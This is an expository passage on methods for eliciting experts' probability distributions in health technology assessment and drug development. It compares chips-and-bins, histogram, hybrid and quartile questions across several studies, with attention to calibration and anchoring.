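Analysts usually consult experts because the true value is unavailable, and for some quantities it always will be. They can add seed questions whose answers they already know, but a good seed question must be close to the experts' subject and have an answer the experts don't know.

Experts are also scarce. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, reviewed 21 projects that used experts' distributions to help judge whether treatments or tests were worth their cost. The 18 that reported the number of experts had between 2 and 23, with a median of six.

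If six experts answer one seed question, their hit rate can change only in steps of about 17 percentage points, and a single surprising true value could make all six look overconfident. Distinguishing a hit rate of 50% from one of 60% would take nearly 400 experts for each method if each answered one question. Asking each expert many questions would reduce that number, but clinicians rarely have the time.

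A cross-over study, in which every expert uses both methods, needs fewer people, but experts may remember their first answers when they use the second method.

### Prostate cancer specialists

Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, ran a cross-over study of this kind as part of a real cost-effectiveness analysis. The analysis compared two drugs for advanced prostate cancer, one of which causes an initial surge in testosterone that can lead to spinal cord compression. The model required an estimate of the proportion of patients with this complication who would become paraplegic. Earlier analysts had no data on this, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

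Grigore and colleagues emailed 27 urologists and oncologists. Fifteen never replied, two said they were not experts on the subject, and three could not arrange a meeting in time. The other seven gave interviews, typically more than three months after the invitation, and six completed the task.

Each specialist answered the same questions with two methods, in random order:

- Histogram: the specialist placed 20 crosses in the columns of a chart, as in roulette.
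- Hybrid: the specialist gave the lowest, highest and most likely values. A spreadsheet split the distance between each extreme and the most likely value in half, and the specialist gave a probability for each of the four resulting intervals.

If someone gave 0% as the lowest value, 10% as the most likely and 50% as the highest, the four intervals would be 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–30% and 30–50%. Both methods therefore use fixed-value questions. Neither asks for a median or quartiles, so the study cannot show whether chips are better or worse than the questions SHELF recommends.

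The two methods could still produce different biases. Someone who spread probability evenly over the four hybrid intervals would get a median of 10%, their own most likely value. On a chart with equal columns, the same habit would pull the median towards the middle.

To limit anchoring between the methods, Grigore and colleagues added a "cooling off" period in which they asked the specialists about their experience of giving opinions and their knowledge of statistics. They considered leaving several days between the methods but thought it impractical. The whole interview averaged 28 minutes, so the specialists could easily have remembered their first answers, which would make the methods look more alike than they are. Randomising the order stops this carry-over from consistently favouring one method but doesn't remove it.

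The seed question was what proportion of all patients starting this type of treatment have clinically significant complications from the testosterone surge. Grigore and colleagues used the answers to weight the specialists. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer compared the specialists' distributions with the published evidence and gave a point to the closest specialist. Each specialist's weight was their share of the points. This method rewards accuracy on one question, but it cannot show whether a specialist's ranges are generally too narrow.

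The table shows the main results. The last two rows are median scores out of 5 from the six specialists who finished.

| Measure | Histogram | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of paraplegia, equal weights | 10% | 14% |
| Average estimate of paraplegia, seed weights | 9% | 19% |
| Cost per extra year of healthy life, equal weights | £174,200 | £162,600 |
| Value of perfect information per patient, equal weights | £6.35 | £9.27 |
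| Ease of use | 4 | 3.5 |
| How faithfully the result showed their beliefs | 4 | 4.5 |

The combined distributions were slightly narrower with the histogram, but a combined distribution also reflects how much the specialists disagree, so this doesn't show that individual specialists were more certain. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the individual answers. One specialist's distribution had a mean close to 100%, which alone should have raised an equally weighted average of six people to around 15%.

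The choice of method did not affect the decision about the drug, because with either method it cost far more than the British threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year of healthy life. The choice had more effect on the case for further research. The value of perfect information (the most it would be worth paying to remove all the uncertainty in the model) was about a third lower with the histogram under either weighting, though nobody knows which method gave the more accurate figure.

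The method also affected which specialists counted as reliable. With the histogram, two of them together received more than 90% of the seed weight, and they gave opposite answers to the main question. The hybrid method spread the weight more evenly.

Most of the seven specialists found the histogram easier, but five would choose the hybrid method in future. One said it was "making me think more". The five included the only specialist who did not finish. That specialist gave up on the histogram, insisting that 20 crosses were not enough.

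All six experts who finished accepted every fitted curve without changes as an accurate picture of their beliefs. Yet the two methods gave different averages for the same quantity, so at least one expert must have approved two different curves. Asking experts to approve their curves can catch gross errors, but it is a weak test of the details.

### What "valid" and "reliable" mean

Practitioners often cite a study by Johnson and colleagues in support of chips. In their method, experts mark their best estimate with an X, then mark limits, then place stickers. In 2010 they tested it on 12 academic specialists in pulmonary hypertension, who judged patients' chances of surviving three years with and without the drug warfarin. The task took a median of ten minutes. Eleven of the 12 found the response format easy to use, and ten found the questions clear.

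The claim that the method is valid rests partly on face validity, which means that its users think it captures what they believe. Eleven specialists said that it did. A check of internal validity found moderate agreement, with a score between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability meant that specialists gave similar answers when they repeated the task, and this agreement was very high, at 0.93.

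Neither result measures calibration. If a specialist's 90% ranges were always half as wide as they should be, they would contain the truth only 59% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. The specialist could still recognise the distribution as their own belief and place the stickers the same way a month later, so the method would pass both tests.

High reliability may also depend on having a facilitator. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes a study in which four behavioural scientists placed stickers to show how strongly IQ was related to school performance among pupils with severe behavioural problems. They received the same questions by post four and a half months later. Three replied, and agreement between their old and new central estimates for pupils with autism was only 0.22. One skipped some questions, and two gave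 an answer that contradicted their other answers. The sticker distributions they did return were similar to the originals.

This study also collected some data on the correlation the scientists were estimating. For pupils with autism, the average of the scientists' combined distribution was 0.66, whereas the correlation in the school's records was 0.11. But the records covered only 11 such pupils, so the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.52 to 0.67. That range is too wide to tell whether the scientists had been overconfident.

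Later researchers have relied on the 2010 result when choosing a method. Higgins, Green and colleagues (2013) studied treatments for lame sheep in *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs Regarding the Treatment*. They say they used roulette because earlier work had shown it to be "feasible, valid and reliable", but that work included no evidence on calibration.

Higgins and colleagues took more care than most to limit anchoring. They trained the vets with six examples of finished distributions, two favouring each treatment and two showing uncertainty about which was better. They put the examples out of sight before the vets gave their own answers.

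### Misunderstood quartiles and distorted chips

The strongest practical argument for roulette comes from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which used SHELF for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* reports that the company's statisticians turned to roulette partly because quartile questions had produced U-shaped distributions. When the group agrees on a single distribution, the statisticians ask for the probability that the drug's effect is below each of three values, which, like roulette, is a fixed-value question.

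One problem specific to chips was that experts often thought they had to build a symmetrical bell shape, because their statistical training had repeatedly shown them normal distributions. This is some evidence from practice for O'Hagan's worry that people arrange chips into a nice shape. The statisticians responded by including lopsided examples when training the experts and asking them about the tails as well as the centre.

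SHELF's guidance prefers quartiles or tertiles because of such distortions, while GlaxoSmithKline's statisticians were more concerned about misunderstanding. In the earlier worked example, the expert's real quartiles were 42 and 60. An expert who misunderstood "quartile" and gave 25 and 90 would make the middle half of the distribution 65 units wide instead of 18. An expert who used chips and gave 20% weight to an even spread over eight bins would have quartiles of 42 and 63, making the middle half about 21 units wide.

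Misunderstanding can therefore distort one person's answer far more than the bins can, but the expert or the facilitator will probably notice a U-shaped curve because it looks so odd. The distortion from bins is smaller and much harder to see, because the expert has just placed the chips and has no reason to doubt them. It may also affect most of the group in the same direction, in which case averaging their answers won't remove it.

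Some misunderstandings are harder to spot, however. An expert who takes the quartiles to mean "fairly low" and "fairly high" might give 35 and 70. The resulting curve would look reasonable, but its middle half would be almost twice as wide as it should be. Quartiles are safer when a facilitator can train the experts and check what they mean by their answers than in a questionnaire that experts fill in alone.

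Neither format prevents wishful thinking. When data were sparse, some of GlaxoSmithKline's experts described the treatment effect they hoped to see instead of the one they expected. The facilitator had to challenge their reasons, and sharing the success rates of earlier drugs at the same stage also helped.

A company that runs this many elicitations could eventually measure calibration, because many of its trials produce results. With 30 results, the hit rate for 50% ranges would have a margin of error of about 18 points. That is just about small enough to detect overconfidence as severe as that of Alpert and Raiffa's students, whose 50% ranges contained a third of the true values. The analysis would have to allow for chance variation in the trial results, and it could not separate the effect of the format from that of the experts using one company's record.

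### The UK reference protocol

In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022) developed reference methods that health-care decision-makers in any country could use to write their own guidance. They found 16 existing guidelines, which had little in common beyond a few basics, such as testing the questions first and asking experts to explain their judgements. Evidence was lacking on most of the other choices, so they also ran their own experiments.

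The usual general-knowledge questions were unsuitable because researchers don't know how much each person knows, so they can't say how wide that person's range should be. *Supplementary material 2*, a document on the design of the experiments, explains that researchers could still compare methods by randomly assigning people to them, but that this might require too many people to be practical.

Bojke and colleagues instead controlled what people knew. Participants learned about an invented medical problem by seeing the results of simulated treatments and then gave distributions using both kinds of question. The researchers could calculate the distribution that the data justified and compare each answer with it.

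Suppose a participant sees 20 simulated patients, of whom 14 recover, and had no reason beforehand to favour any recovery rate. The data justify a distribution with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the participant's distribution has a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio of the participant's standard deviation to the justified one is 0.5, and the participant is overconfident. This ratio can be calculated from a single answer, whereas detecting overconfidence from a hit rate takes many questions.

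Bojke and colleagues concluded that fixed-probability and fixed-value questions were equally suitable for representing uncertainty accurately, with some preference for chips and bins. They therefore allow either but advise each organisation to choose one and use it consistently. For decisions outside national assessments of health technologies, they suggest that fixed-value questions may suit experts who are new to elicitation or cannot be trained face to face.

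Their guidance has the best claim of any on this choice to rest on calibration data. But equal accuracy doesn't mean that either method produced well-calibrated judgements, since participants could have been equally overconfident with both. The participants also knew that the simulated patients were relevant. A real clinician has to judge how closely past patients resemble the ones in the question, and can easily overlook that extra uncertainty.

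Their full project report, *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, classes avoiding unnecessary anchors as a remedy for bias with consistent support, but the choice between fixed-value and fixed-probability questions as one on which the evidence conflicts.

The evidence on question order is also weak. Several guidelines recommend asking separately for a lower bound, an upper bound and a median, but Bojke and colleagues describe the support for this advice as generally anecdotal. They still suggest asking for the plausible bounds first as one way to reduce bias. Soll and Klayman's experiments support asking for each bound separately, but not asking for the bounds before the median.

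### What practitioners choose

In the review by Soares and colleagues, ten of the 21 projects used fixed-value questions and seven used fixed-probability questions. At least seven used chips and bins, and four asked for quartiles. The project teams defended their choices with small pilots, general research, earlier use in the same field, or claims that experts would find a method easy.

One team chose fixed-value questions because earlier research suggested that they produce wider distributions. Of these reasons, this one is the most closely related to calibration, but a wider distribution is better only if the narrower one was overconfident.

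The pilots were largely inconclusive. In one, two of the three experts preferred giving 95% ranges over placing chips. In another, dividing the range into six intervals produced very narrow distributions, and overlapping intervals confused the experts.

The European Food Safety Authority's use of roulette for sodium is another precedent. The evidence was too limited to establish how much sodium people need, so the experts reviewing it expressed their uncertainty as a distribution. *Dietary reference values for sodium* explains that the authority's panel used this and other evidence to set 2.0 grams a day as a safe and adequate intake for adults. There is no known true value to compare with the experts' distribution, so it provides no calibration data. The authority also specifies quartiles in its version of the Delphi method, so its example does not clearly favour either format.

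Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, use chips for a narrower purpose. Their method works like this:

1. The expert gives a minimum and a maximum and places chips between them.
2. The expert checks the curve that the software fits to the chips. The software keeps only its mean.
3. The expert gives a reasonable lower and upper bound for that mean.
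4. The expert checks a second curve, based on the mean and the two bounds, and adjusts the bounds if necessary.
5. The analyst uses the second curve.

The final measure of uncertainty therefore comes from two directly stated bounds, which the expert gives after seeing a central value. SHELF's developers ask for the range first to avoid this. Veen and colleagues accept that their order could cause anchoring, and rely on the expert to correct any anchoring when looking at the graph.

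The fitting step also assumes that the bounds are very likely to contain the true value. The software enters the mean 100 times and each bound 10 times, as if they were 120 observations. When the bounds are equally far from the mean, the fitted curve places about 98.6% of its probability between them, although the expert never states that figure. If the bounds miss the true value almost half the time, as the extreme values from Alpert and Raiffa's students did, the curve will be far too narrow.

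In one test, four regional directors of a financial institution forecast average turnover per professional for the first quarter of 2016. The actual average was 2.29, on a scale that disguised the real figures. The directors' forecasts were centred on 1.97, 2.15, 2.16 and 2.35, and only the last director's curve would have given an 80% range containing the actual figure. Veen and colleagues treat the close match between that forecast and the actual figure as a sign of validity. Four forecasts of one number are too few to establish a hit rate, but the other three give little support for that conclusion.

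They chose chips because the method gives visual feedback, is popular, and had been claimed to be valid by Johnson and colleagues, among others. In their own trial of the software, three of nine university-educated adults did not understand what the chips meant in at least one version. All nine still said the fitted curve represented their beliefs accurately.

Roulette is also the more common choice in clinical trials. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, examined 41 publications from 1996 to 2024. They cite 16 as examples of roulette (chips and bins) and two as examples of quantiles, although more than half of the 41 used some version of SHELF. The appeal is again that experts find chips intuitive. These numbers measure how popular the methods are, because Morgan and colleagues set out to describe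 common practice and paid less attention to how well the methods performed.

In their own comparison of the two methods, they credit quantiles with some advantages. A facilitator can explain the precise definition of a quantile step by step, and the answers depend less on the facilitator's choice of range and bins. These advantages are hard to use without training, and only 22 of the 41 publications reported any. Many teams used questionnaires, and experts who completed one without a statistician's help sometimes answered on the wrong scale. Such experts would probably misunderstand quartiles too, which may be one reason why chips are so popular. But if they used chips, they would also have nobody to help them check whether a neat, symmetrical pile matched their beliefs.
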